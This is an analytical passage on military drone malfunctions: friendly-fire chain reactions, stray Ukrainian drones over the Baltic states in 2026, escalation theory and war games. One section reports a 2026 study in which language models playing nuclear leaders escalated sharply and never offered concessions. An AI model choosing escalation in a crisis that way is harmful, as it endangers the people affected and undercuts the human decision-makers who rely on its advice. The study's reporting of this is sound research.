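| 1% | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4.75% | 0.95 | 20 |
| 6% | 1.2 | Grows until something stops it |

The total number of shots rises slowly at first and then very fast. Going from 1% to 2% adds less than half a shot, while going from 4% to 4.75% adds 15. A commander could also make the chain grow without any change in software, just by packing the drones more closely. At 4%, the chain dies out with 20 observers but grows with 30.

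Tests might not reveal this danger. Even at 6%, the chain ends by chance about two times in three, because the first few shots happen not to provoke more. Four separate trials would all end this way about one time in five, and the testers might then approve a fleet capable of destroying much of itself.

The simplest safeguard is to let only one drone respond to each shot, which keeps R from exceeding 1 however many drones are watching. If each of the 20 observers has a 6% chance of misclassifying the shooter, there is a 71% chance that at least one will, and the expected total is 3.4 shots. If two observers must agree before one of them fires, the chance of a mistaken response falls to 34% and the expected total to 1.5 shots. These figures assume that the observers err independently and that they have a working link through which to agree on which drone fires.

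A chain could start without any misjudgement in the usual sense. Programmers might reasonably include a rule that any drone that fires on a friendly drone is faulty. Every observer would then judge the shooter faulty, so p would be 100%. With 20 observers, R would be 20, and a justified shot at a faulty drone would draw fire from all of them. Requiring two votes, or even ten, would not prevent this, because all the observers would agree. Even if only one drone were allowed to respond, R would be 1, and each shooter would become the next target until no drone was left to fire.

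The rule therefore needs an exception for authorised shots, and the other drones must receive notice of the authorisation before they react. The commander or the shooter could send it as a coded message. But jamming might block that message just when many healthy drones had lost contact and begun to look faulty.

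## Stray Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states in 2026

On 19 May 2026, a Romanian fighter on a NATO mission shot down a drone over Estonia. The drone was probably Ukrainian and on its way to a target in Russia. Estonia and Romania both support Ukraine, so the drone almost certainly belonged to a friendly state, but neither country owned it or could send it commands.

Other Ukrainian drones had already strayed into the Baltic states in March, during Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea. Within about 48 hours, one came down in each of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. According to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026), the most serious crash was at Estonia's Auvere power station, where a drone hit the chimney. Nobody was hurt and the plant kept running. As far as is publicly known, such drones fly to coordinates stored before launch and do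 not choose their own targets, so they are automated rather than autonomous.

### From the first alert to the debris

Shortly before 11 a.m. on 19 May, Latvian sensors picked up a possible threat. According to the Latvian National Armed Forces' *Press Conference Provides Information on the Situation in Latvian Airspace* (2026), the military activated NATO fighters, reinforced air defences on the eastern border, told people in nine municipalities to go indoors and warned Estonia. Estonian radar then detected a drone moving into southern Estonia, and the country sent alerts to six counties.

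The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) says the drone entered from Russia at noon and an F-16 shot it down at 12:14. European Pravda's *Estonia shoots down "stray" drone for first time, likely Ukrainian* (2026) puts the site about 80 kilometres from the Russian border. The drone would have needed to average about 340 kilometres an hour to cover that distance in 14 minutes, which is fast for a long-range propeller drone, so it may have crossed the border a little before noon. Even so, the Estonians had far less time than the Americans who shot down the Reaper in 2009.

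Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, explained the decision to the public broadcaster in ERR News' *Defense minister*. Officials considered the danger to populated areas and how they could respond, and expected little or no damage on the ground. Two Romanian F-16s were already in the air on a training flight. Without them, Portuguese fighters would have taken off from an Estonian base and reached the drone a few minutes later.

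A control centre in Latvia guided the F-16s, which were based in Lithuania. The pilots identified the drone by sight and fired one missile. Identification mattered because a NATO exercise in southern Estonia was using many drones of its own. The Baltic states were sharing what they saw, unlike the American agencies whose laser destroyed a border patrol drone in Texas.

The wreck fell at the edge of a field near the village of Kablaküla. In ERR News' *Intruding drone shot down by Romanian fighter jet in Estonia*, a resident describes a loud blast, then the drone falling, then another blast close to the ground. According to the report, the wreck was about 30 metres from the nearest home. Pevkur, citing the police, said the distance was hundreds of metres but conceded that nobody had measured it. He also said that nobody can predict exactly where a drone shot down at 300 metres will land. The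 only reported damage was to a small patch of forest, which was probably partly due to luck.

In Latvia, meanwhile, allied fighter jets searched the places where sensors had indicated an object and found nothing. The armed forces said that sensors sometimes register things that pose no threat, so the Latvian alarm may have concerned the same drone, a different one or no drone at all. The last alerts stayed in force until 2:02 p.m.

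### Ukraine's apology and Russia's threat

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, apologised to Pevkur by phone the same day. Foreign ministry spokesman Heorhii Tykhyi apologised publicly to Estonia and "all of our Baltic friends". The ministry also accused Moscow of deliberately sending Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, as Fornusek reports in *NATO jet downs suspected stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia*. Pevkur blamed Russia too, but again asked Ukraine to keep its flight paths as far from NATO territory as possible. According to AFP's *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia* (2026), he said Ukraine had neither asked for nor received permission to use Estonian airspace.

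Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, claimed that Ukraine was about to launch drones from the Baltic states and had already sent personnel to Latvia. The SVR warned that NATO membership would not protect Latvia from "just retribution". Latvia denied the claim, and the Los Angeles Times' *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) notes that the SVR offered no evidence.

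There is no sign that the shootdown provoked this threat. The SVR accused Latvia of helping with future attacks and did not complain about the drone destroyed over Estonia, and Russia had made similar threats before. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, dates the statement to 18 May, the day before the shootdown. According to Euromaidan Press' *ISW*, the institute believed Russia was preparing a pretext for violating Baltic and Finnish airspace or for other military action.

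Russia's ambassador repeated the accusation at the UN Security Council on 19 May. Reuters' *Russia says Latvia could face retaliation despite NATO, drawing sharp US rebuke* (2026) reports that Latvia's envoy called it "pure fiction" and that the American deputy ambassador said the United States would keep all its NATO commitments. Meduza's *Latvia summons Russian diplomat over Moscow's claim that Ukraine plans drone strikes* (2026) reports that Latvia then handed the head of the Russian embassy a formal protest. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, suggested that the Baltic states invoke NATO's collective defence clause against Ukraine.

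### What is established about the jamming

Russia certainly jams satellite navigation signals in the region and spoofs them by broadcasting false ones. A jammed drone has to estimate its position, and its errors grow with distance. Spoofing makes a drone correct an error that does not exist. If a drone is flying north through Russia, just east of the Estonian border, and a false signal places it 30 kilometres east of its true position, its autopilot will steer 30 kilometres west to get back on course and enter Estonia.

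Whether Russia sends drones into NATO countries on purpose is much less certain. Ukrainian officials say it does, including one cited in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). In March, Western officials were still describing the crashes as accidents. In August, The Times of London treated deliberate spoofing as a possibility, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

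Accidents are enough to explain what happened. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and over that distance a constant heading error of three degrees puts a drone about 52 kilometres off course. The Auvere power station is less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking on the night of the crash. Russian operators would probably have to track a drone and keep adjusting the false signal to send it to a chosen place. Jamming a wide area around a port, however, can push drones off course without anyone choosing where they go. Russia gains from the confusion whether or not it steered the drones, so that benefit is weak evidence of intent.

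Even a drone's origin can be hard to prove. In March, the head of Estonia's security service confirmed that the Auvere drone was Ukrainian. But in October, prosecutors closed the case because they could not reliably determine its origin from the surviving parts, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). InternetUA reports that the prosecutors had consulted Ukrainian experts but still could not identify the origin. They found no evidence of a deliberate attack on Estonia.

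### The fall of Latvia's government

The stray drones had done their greatest political damage before the shootdown. On 7 May, three drones entered Latvia. One crashed, one hit an empty oil storage facility near the town of Rēzekne, and one flew out again. Nobody was hurt, but residents complained that the authorities sent no phone warning until an hour after one of the crashes, according to a BBC report carried in Ada Derana's *Latvian PM resigns after row over stray Ukrainian drones* (2026).

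Latvia's prime minister, Evika Siliņa, forced out her defence minister, Andris Sprūds. His party, the Progressives, then left the coalition, and she lost her majority and resigned on 14 May. The drones triggered the collapse but were not its only cause. The coalition had been under strain for months over several issues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Latvian prime minister resigns after controversy over stray Ukrainian drones* (2026), and an election was due in October. In September, Siliņa said that the conflict with Sprūds had been brewing for some time, according to nra.lv's *Siliņa beidzot atklāj, kā patiesībā notika Sprūda atlaišana no amata* (2026).

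Sprūds lost his post over drones that nobody had shot down and warnings that had come late. Ministers in neighbouring countries almost certainly noticed, though there is no evidence that his departure influenced Pevkur twelve days later. It could push a minister to shoot when holding fire would be safer. But if debris from a shot killed someone, the political damage would probably be worse than it was in Latvia.

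Relations with Ukraine also suffered a little. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, told the Kyiv Independent that repeated incursions would start to change public opinion (*How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026). Poland's defence minister said Ukraine had to be more precise. But Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said in June that fallen drones were worth accepting to see Russia defeated, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews.ua.

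### Later incidents, up to 27 November

In June, a resident of Rõuge, in southern Estonia, found another drone in a field. Estonia's security service said it carried five kilograms of explosives, according to RT's *ERR* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying an Estonian broadcaster's report.

On 14 August, NATO fighters shot down a drone over eastern Latvia. The defence ministry blamed Russian electronic warfare for the intrusion but described the drone only as "foreign". A military spokeswoman could not say how close it had been to populated areas, according to AFP's *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace*.

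On 1 September, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia. One flew towards the city of Narva but turned back before the border. Another entered south-eastern Estonia. Turkish fighters took off but did not fire, and neither drone crashed in Estonia or caused damage, as Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*.

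In mid-September, NATO fighters apparently shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time, though the evidence is thin. YAC News' *Nato jets battle Russian drones over Europe as eastern-flank incursions escalate* (2026) mentions the shootdown under a headline about Russian drones. UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone* says that what was probably the same drone came from Belarus. Coming from Belarus does not show who launched it, because the Ukrainian drone that crashed in Lithuania in March had also flown over Belarus.

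On the night of 10 November, a drone entered Lithuania from Belarus and flew north through the county around Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. NATO jets tried twice to shoot it down and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). Lithuania's military chief said that pilots had at times held their fire to protect civilians and that the weather had then worsened, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Tiêm kích NATO 2 lần phóng tên lửa nhưng vẫn bắn trượt*. One missile missed and self-destructed, and its debris fell in Lithuania.

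The drone flew on into Latvia and then Estonia. Lithuania's defence minister thought the night's drones were most likely Ukrainian, but nobody established this one's origin. The number of drones that entered Baltic airspace is also unclear. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, report at least four. An earlier account, Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026), reports that three had stayed out of Lithuania and only one of those had entered Latvia.

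On 27 November, a drone briefly crossed Latvia's eastern border. Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, a cheaper means of attack than a fighter. The interceptor returned to its launch site. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that the military did not identify the intruder or say whether it had been destroyed. A few hours later, Estonia scrambled fighters and sounded an alert across six counties.

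### Destroying a weapon that belongs to a friend

Unlike the Reaper's commanders in 2009, the Baltic governments did not know what the drones carried and could not try to regain control of them. Even after the shootdown, Pevkur did not know whether the drone had carried explosives, but he pointed out that its fuel made it dangerous on the ground anyway.

The drone's price mattered less than the Reaper's had, because Ukraine never expected to get a one-way attack drone back. Almost all the expected harm of shooting at it therefore came from what might fall on people. The main reason to wait was the chance that the drone would leave on its own.

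Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the land ahead is built up and that a drone left alone will crash at random unless it leaves the country. Shooting it down over a forest carries a 0.5% risk that the wreck hits a building. If the drone has a 60% chance of leaving, the risk from leaving it alone is 0.8% (40% of 2%), so shooting is safer. If it has an 80% chance of leaving, that risk falls to 0.4%, and the pilot should hold fire. The two risks are equal when the chance of leaving is 75%, or somewhat lower once the chance of a miss is included.

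But a drone that leaves one country may enter another. On 11 November, the danger to Lithuania ended when the drone crossed into Latvia, where people then had to take shelter. A government that considers only the risk to its own citizens will therefore hold fire too often. The shared surveillance and NATO fighters help prevent this, because the officers guiding them can consider the risk to all three countries.

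An autonomous weapon would make the decision harder. A drone that flies to stored coordinates may hit almost anything when its navigation fails, but it doesn't search for a target, whereas one that uses a camera to search for fuel tanks might find some in the wrong country. A government would therefore have much less reason to expect such a weapon to crash harmlessly in a field. Nothing published suggests that a drone found its target this way at Rēzekne.

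### The choices and their results

Letting the drones fly on turned out well more often than the political reaction suggests. According to UNIAN's summary of The Times, about ten strayed between March and August, causing no casualties and only minor damage to energy sites. That record is reassuring, but it covers few drones, and a single warhead hitting a block of flats would change it completely. The drone in Rõuge still had its explosives aboard, which shows that even a drone that lands quietly may endanger whoever finds it.

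Jamming is poorly suited to stopping these drones, though it looks cheaper than a missile. Most had probably strayed because of jamming or spoofing, and more interference might only make their paths less predictable. It would not necessarily bring them down, and it could disrupt civil aircraft. The accounts of these incidents don't describe any Baltic government trying to jam the drones.

Asking Ukraine to end the flight would be the best option if the drone could still receive an order. The two governments were in touch immediately on 19 May, but Pevkur would not discuss what information they exchanged, and it isn't publicly known whether Ukraine could have sent the drone a command. Under heavy jamming, the drone might not have received it. Ukraine could help more by choosing routes further from NATO territory before launch and warning its neighbours when an attack was under way. A Ukrainian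 official told the Kyiv Independent Kyiv was in daily contact with its Baltic allies about preventing stray drones, but did not describe the measures.

Shooting at stray drones worked in May and August but failed in November. After the May success, Romania's defence minister said an F-16 could shoot down a drone only if several conditions were met at once, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian F-16 shoots down drone in Estonia during NATO air policing mission* (2026). In May the fighters were already airborne, it was midday, the pilots could see the target and the ground below was mostly empty. In November it was night, the weather was bad and the drone passed close to a large city. The May decision was reasonable, but it is a poor basis for a rule that every stray drone should be shot down.

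Early, credible warnings cost little compared with a missile and could protect people whether the drone crashed, flew on or came down in pieces. Latvia's government fell partly because it was slow to send them. Too many warnings would also do harm, since people may stop sheltering after several false alarms.

### How far the incidents escalated

The incidents did not lead to fighting between Russia and a NATO country. Russian officials made accusations and threats, but as far as is publicly known, Russia had not carried out its threat against Latvia by 27 November. The Baltic states protested, and NATO sent up fighters many times. The fighters fired on drones, but never on crewed aircraft or at targets in Russia.

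The shootdown of 19 May did not turn Ukraine against Estonia either. Ukraine apologised for the drone and did not complain about losing it, although the apology does not settle who is legally responsible for any damage. Večernji list's *Rusima propao podli plan*, relaying an article in Politico, reports that the Baltic governments, NATO's secretary general and the president of the European Commission sided against Russia, and concludes that Russia had so far failed to divide Ukraine from its Baltic allies.

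Political damage inside the Baltic states did grow, as did the number of occasions on which pilots might have to shoot. The restraint in May was also partly due to the drone being Ukrainian. Russia could exploit the incident, but it could not claim that NATO had destroyed a Russian aircraft. That may not be true of every drone that crosses the border. Latvia judged that one which entered its airspace on 1 November was probably a Russian Geran attack drone, according to Pogled.info, a Bulgarian site and a weak source for this. The drone flew back towards Russia without being shot down.

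## How a malfunction could escalate: theory and war games

The stray drones over the Baltic states in 2026 led to threats and protests, but not to fighting between Russia and NATO. In a tenser place, a malfunction could start a fight or widen one in three ways:

- The faulty weapon kills people or destroys something in another state, which hits back.
- The owner tries to destroy the weapon, and a neighbour takes the fighter or the missile for an attack.
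- Automated systems on both sides answer each other's moves before people can stop them.

The armed drone in the border case could do all of this in one night. Shooting it down early prevents the harm, but the neighbour could misread the shot. If both sides have automated defences, the shot may also start an exchange of fire between them.

### Escalation that nobody intends

In his book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the American political scientist Barry Posen explained how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union could become nuclear against the wishes of both sides. NATO aircraft would attack Soviet air-defence radars to clear a path to their targets, and NATO submarines would hunt Soviet ones. These ordinary military operations could also weaken Soviet defences against a nuclear strike and sink submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders might conclude that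 NATO was about to disarm them, and use their nuclear weapons while they still had them.

Posen gave three reasons this could happen: steps one side takes to protect itself look threatening to the other, armed forces prefer to attack, and commanders in a war know little about what is going on.

In Posen's cases, commanders acted deliberately but misjudged how their actions would look. A malfunctioning drone crosses a border without orders, but his theory applies well to the decision to send a fighter after it, because a purely protective flight looks to the other side like an approaching attack.

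Richard Smoke, another theorist of escalation, argued that a conflict escalates when someone crosses a limit that both sides recognise, however small the act, according to a summary in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. Such limits include a border and the first killing. A malfunctioning weapon can cross either without anyone deciding to, and the other state can see that the limit was crossed but not that nobody ordered it.

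### When the weapon harms another state

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's automated Aegis system had worked and the crew had misread it. The crew also fired despite conflicting data, so The Forge is probably unfair to blame Aegis for identifying the airliner as a fighter.

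Washington insisted that it was an accident, but Iranian leaders called it deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The Forge treats this as a case of escalation. But Iran was exhausted by eight years of war with Iraq, and it accepted a United Nations ceasefire about two weeks later. A government may reject the explanation of an accident and still decide that it is too weakened to retaliate.

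Researchers at Stanford University studied a malfunction more directly in a war game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024, *Human vs. Machine*). The teams advised the American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats were harassing an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The ships had a new AI system that could choose targets and fire for the whole group, and each team recommended how far to trust it. The president used the system regardless of their advice. A destroyer linked to the system then opened fire on the boats and killed Chinese fishermen.

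The organisers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended, and gave each team one of two accounts of China's reaction. In the milder one, China condemned the shooting but called for calm, and its boats withdrew. In the other, China claimed control over the sea and air around Taiwan. The teams responded differently to the two accounts. Some teams had heard that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time and others 95–99%, but this difference had no detectable effect on the rules they set for its use.

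Teams that had begun with restraint had a 65% chance of acting aggressively after the shooting, compared with 94% for teams that had begun aggressively. These figures seem more alarming than they are because the study counted defending, deterring, economic sanctions and gathering intelligence as aggressive. Of the options after the shooting, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalation.

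The game also put the experts on the side whose weapon had failed, while the organisers wrote the victim's reaction. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a later version with the same design, which Keating, a Vox journalist, played in autumn 2025. He and the other players acted as Chinese officials. Every group required a person to approve each shot, but in the script the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American soldiers. American politicians then called for payback, and the president came close to an alliance with Taiwan. This reaction is believable, but no player chose it, so these games are better evidence of how owners behave after a malfunction than of whether victims retaliate.

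### When the shot looks like an attack

Suppose the owner sends a fighter after the drone in the border case. If the fighter chases the drone from behind, it flies fast towards the border and fires in that direction, so a missile that misses may cross it. If the fighter gets ahead of the drone and turns round, it can fire back into its own country, but it has to go closer to the border first, and the crew may not have time.

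The neighbour's radar may not detect a small or stealthy drone, in which case its officers would see a fighter launch a missile at no apparent target. If they do see the drone, they may mistake it for the first wave of an attack and the fighter for the second.

Software may have labelled these tracks before any officer looks at them. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes how a missile warning over the Korean Peninsula would probably pass through automated processing, the merging of data from several sensors, and networked command systems before it reached a person. Each layer saves time, but an officer who gets the label "missile launch" without the drone's earlier track lacks the one piece of information that would explain the shot.

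### The flash crash and the "flash war"

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered less than an hour later. Trading programs had reacted to one another's sales faster than people could follow. Scharre warns in Foreign Policy (2018) that automated weapons could cause a "flash war" in the same way.

In the border case, escalation could begin when an automated battery fires at the drone. The neighbour's defences detect the missile, classify it as an attack and fire at the battery. The battery's own defences and any others nearby then respond. Each system works as its designers intended, while the crews on both sides are still trying to find out what the first missile was for.

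Scharre points out that the comparison fails because battlefields have nothing like the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the 2010 crash, which halt trading in a share whose price moves too fast. During the crash, according to the American regulators' joint report, an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in one key contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two hostile states have no authority above them that can impose a pause, and a missile strike can't be reversed afterwards.

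A pause is also safer for a trader than for an army. A firm that switches off its trading programs in a falling market may lose some money if it still holds shares, but a battery that stops firing may be destroyed.

Weapons, however, are slower than trading programs. Missiles take time to fly and launchers run out of them, so a flash war between air defences would probably last minutes rather than milliseconds. The danger of an instant exchange is greater in jamming and cyberattacks. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, says a defender in these fields has little choice but to let machines react on their own.

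A malfunction can escalate within minutes. On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off after a recorded exercise was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters running it and taken for a real missile attack. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts that built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes and that the aircraft returned. The checks worked because nobody had yet done anything irreversible. An automated battery with orders to respond within one minute would have fired before the error was found.

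States could still build their own circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests safeguards that automatically restrict AI-driven systems once a conflict's intensity passes a set threshold. Such limits could work even if only one side adopts them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that state A's systems fire an average of 1.5 shots for every shot they detect from state B, and B's fire 1.2 for every shot from A. Each full exchange multiplies the firing by 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, so it keeps growing. If A limits its systems to one shot for every two from B, the factor falls to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the firing dies out.

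The objection is that A cannot tell a malfunction from a real attack in the first minute, so the limit would leave it badly defended against a real one. A government that expects a surprise attack will probably reject the limit. It is easier to justify for systems that fire back at the other side's launchers than for those that only shoot down incoming missiles, because A can delay firing back for a few minutes without leaving its own people exposed.

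### RAND's war game of 2020

RAND, an American research institute, ran the best-known game on this subject for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. They wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

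The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The carrier was not very modern, so this had little effect.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched.
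3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
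6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued. Wong had wondered beforehand whether robots might just destroy each other and nobody would care. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards.

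RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its war game. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Players had signaled resolve by changing their systems' level of autonomy. This is risky because a weapon on a more autonomous setting can do more damage if it malfunctions.

The report's most useful distinction is between who decides and who is in the line of fire. If people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, people have time to reconsider and few casualties to avenge. Escalation is more likely if machines decide and people are exposed. In the game, China was closer to this more dangerous arrangement. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer one, but it left the initiative with China.

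The game's moves offer less support for the conclusion about speed. The Americans had time to be puzzled by the lone destroyer, and they and the Japanese apparently decided to sink the crewed submarine after concluding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. The game is better evidence that people misread a machine's plan and attack uncrewed targets too readily. None of the reported moves involved a malfunction, so the game bears on the border case only indirectly.

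A single game cannot show how likely escalation is. Even if such a crisis escalated only once in 20 times, there would be a 5% chance of seeing escalation in one game. Different players might have ignored the destroyer or spared the submarine. The forces were also imaginary, since neither China nor the United States had deployed autonomous systems on that scale in 2020. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games.

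### Games with AI players in 2026

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a study in which three language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* explains that on each turn both models announced their intentions and then acted, so each could decide whether to trust the other. The models never used any of their eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. A nuclear threat made the opponent de-escalate only about a quarter of the time.

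Press reports differ on how many games reached the use of nuclear weapons. Live Science reports about 75%, while Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first gives 95% but later applies that figure to nuclear signalling. The study had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared.

In the study's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained, but it escalated sharply when it had to act by a set time. A stray weapon imposes the same kind of deadline, which would be a reason to keep such models out of decisions about stray weapons. However, a commander with a drone ten minutes from the border would be asking a much narrower question than the models faced.

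The results may also depend heavily on the instructions given to the models. Keating notes that other researchers have prompted models to give less escalatory advice. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game with AI players as two nuclear-armed neighbours in a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows the source of such escalation. Until the source is known, these games are weak evidence of what a different model would do in a different crisis.

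AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, but that arms races, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to go to war. Human decisions also seem the more realistic worry when a weapon malfunctions, because people short of time and information would have to decide what the incident meant.

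### Destroying the weapon as a signal

A state that destroys its own drone may be able to show a rival that the incursion was a mistake. The rival has to judge how likely the state would be to destroy the drone after a deliberate incursion, and how likely after an accidental one.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reasoned this way in September 1983, when an early-warning system reported five American missiles. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He correctly judged the alert to be false. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

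Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the rival's initial belief that the incursion was deliberate, d the chance that the owner would destroy the drone after a deliberate incursion, and a the chance that it would do so after an accident. Once the rival has seen the owner destroy the drone, its belief should be:

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

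Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival initially sees a 40% chance that the incursion was deliberate, and that owners destroy their drones after 60% of accidental incursions but only 5% of deliberate ones. If the rival sees the owner destroy the drone, its estimate falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.36), or about 5%.

The signal gets weaker if states learn to fake accidents. A state could send a drone over a rival's base, collect the pictures by radio, and then shoot the drone down and apologise.

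| Chance that the owner destroys the drone after a deliberate incursion | Rival's belief if the owner destroys it | Rival's belief if the owner does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 61% |
| 30% | 25% | 54% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% |

In the bottom row, a faker destroys the drone as often as an honest owner does, so the rival learns nothing from its destruction. The last column shows that a good signal has a drawback, because if honest states usually destroy their stray drones, a state that holds fire looks guilty, even if it did so only because there were villages below.

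Faking a malfunction costs more if the drone is expensive, because the owner destroys an aircraft it could have flown home. Shooting down a $13 million Reaper is therefore a stronger signal that the malfunction was real than shooting down a cheap attack drone that would never have come back. An owner also has little reason to fake a malfunction if it destroys the drone before the border, because the drone hasn't photographed or attacked anything on the other side. If the weapon is autonomous, the excuse that it chose the target by itself is more believable, which helps an honest owner but also makes the excuse more tempting for a dishonest one.

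The result also depends on how suspicious the rival was to begin with. If the rival starts out 80% sure that the incursion was deliberate, the same honest signal leaves it 25% sure instead of 5%. This fits the Stanford game, in which the experts responded differently to the same accident depending on what they had heard about China's intentions.

All this assumes that the rival understands what it has seen. The Maritime Executive's *Fear, Pride or Miscalculation Could Start a War in the Pacific* describes a war game in which the American team secretly carried out a deadly strike on a Chinese naval target off South Africa, expecting it to deter Beijing. The Chinese team saw it as escalation and retaliated. The experts in this game misread each other, so a radar crew could also misread a missile at night.

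An owner that shoots its malfunctioning weapon can make a rival less suspicious on average and still make retaliation more likely. Suppose the rival strikes back only if it is at least 80% sure that the incursion was deliberate. If the owner holds fire, the rival is 61% sure and does nothing. If the owner shoots, there is a 90% chance that the rival understands and becomes only 5% sure, but a 10% chance that it mistakes the missile for an attack and becomes 90% sure. Its average belief falls from 61% to about 14%, but the chance of retaliation rises from zero to 10%.

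The owner can reduce that 10% by calling the rival before firing to say where the drone is and what is about to happen. The owner could be lying, but the rival can at least check the prediction against its own radar. This requires a working line between the two sides and someone to answer it within minutes, which is one reason *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement between states on incidents with autonomous systems.

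### Whether states absorb the loss of a drone more easily

Many analysts expect drones to make crises safer because no crew dies when one goes down. The best evidence comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg, who used war games and surveys to compare how military officers respond to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. According to The Forge, he found that officers retaliate less aggressively when they lose a drone.

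In two real incidents, the United States also held back from a military strike after losing a drone. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States launched cyberattacks on Iranian radar and missile systems instead. Trump said at the time that having an American aboard would have made a big difference. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. The Reaper was lost, and the United States protested but did not strike back.

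The Forge draws the opposite lesson from both incidents, arguing that Iran and Russia took risks they would have avoided with a crewed aircraft. It calls this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences or the consequences seem small. Iran also misjudged the American reaction, and the United States came within an hour of launching a military strike.

Both readings can be right, because drones may make incidents more common but each one less dangerous. If there are four times as many incidents and each is a third as likely to escalate, the total risk rises by a third. Nobody has good figures for how much drones change the number of incidents or the chance that each escalates. The two incidents are better evidence for restraint after a loss than for moral hazard, because the American decisions are on record, while the Iranian and Russian motives are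 inferred.

But a state that shows restraint when it loses a drone may still retaliate when a drone attacks it. In February 2018, an armed Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria, and Israel shot it down. Israel then bombed the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia stepped in to calm the situation. The drone's incursion provoked the fighting, not its loss, and the fighting grew once crewed aircraft were involved. Similarly, in RAND's game, China fired missiles at the fleets only after it had lost a crewed submarine.

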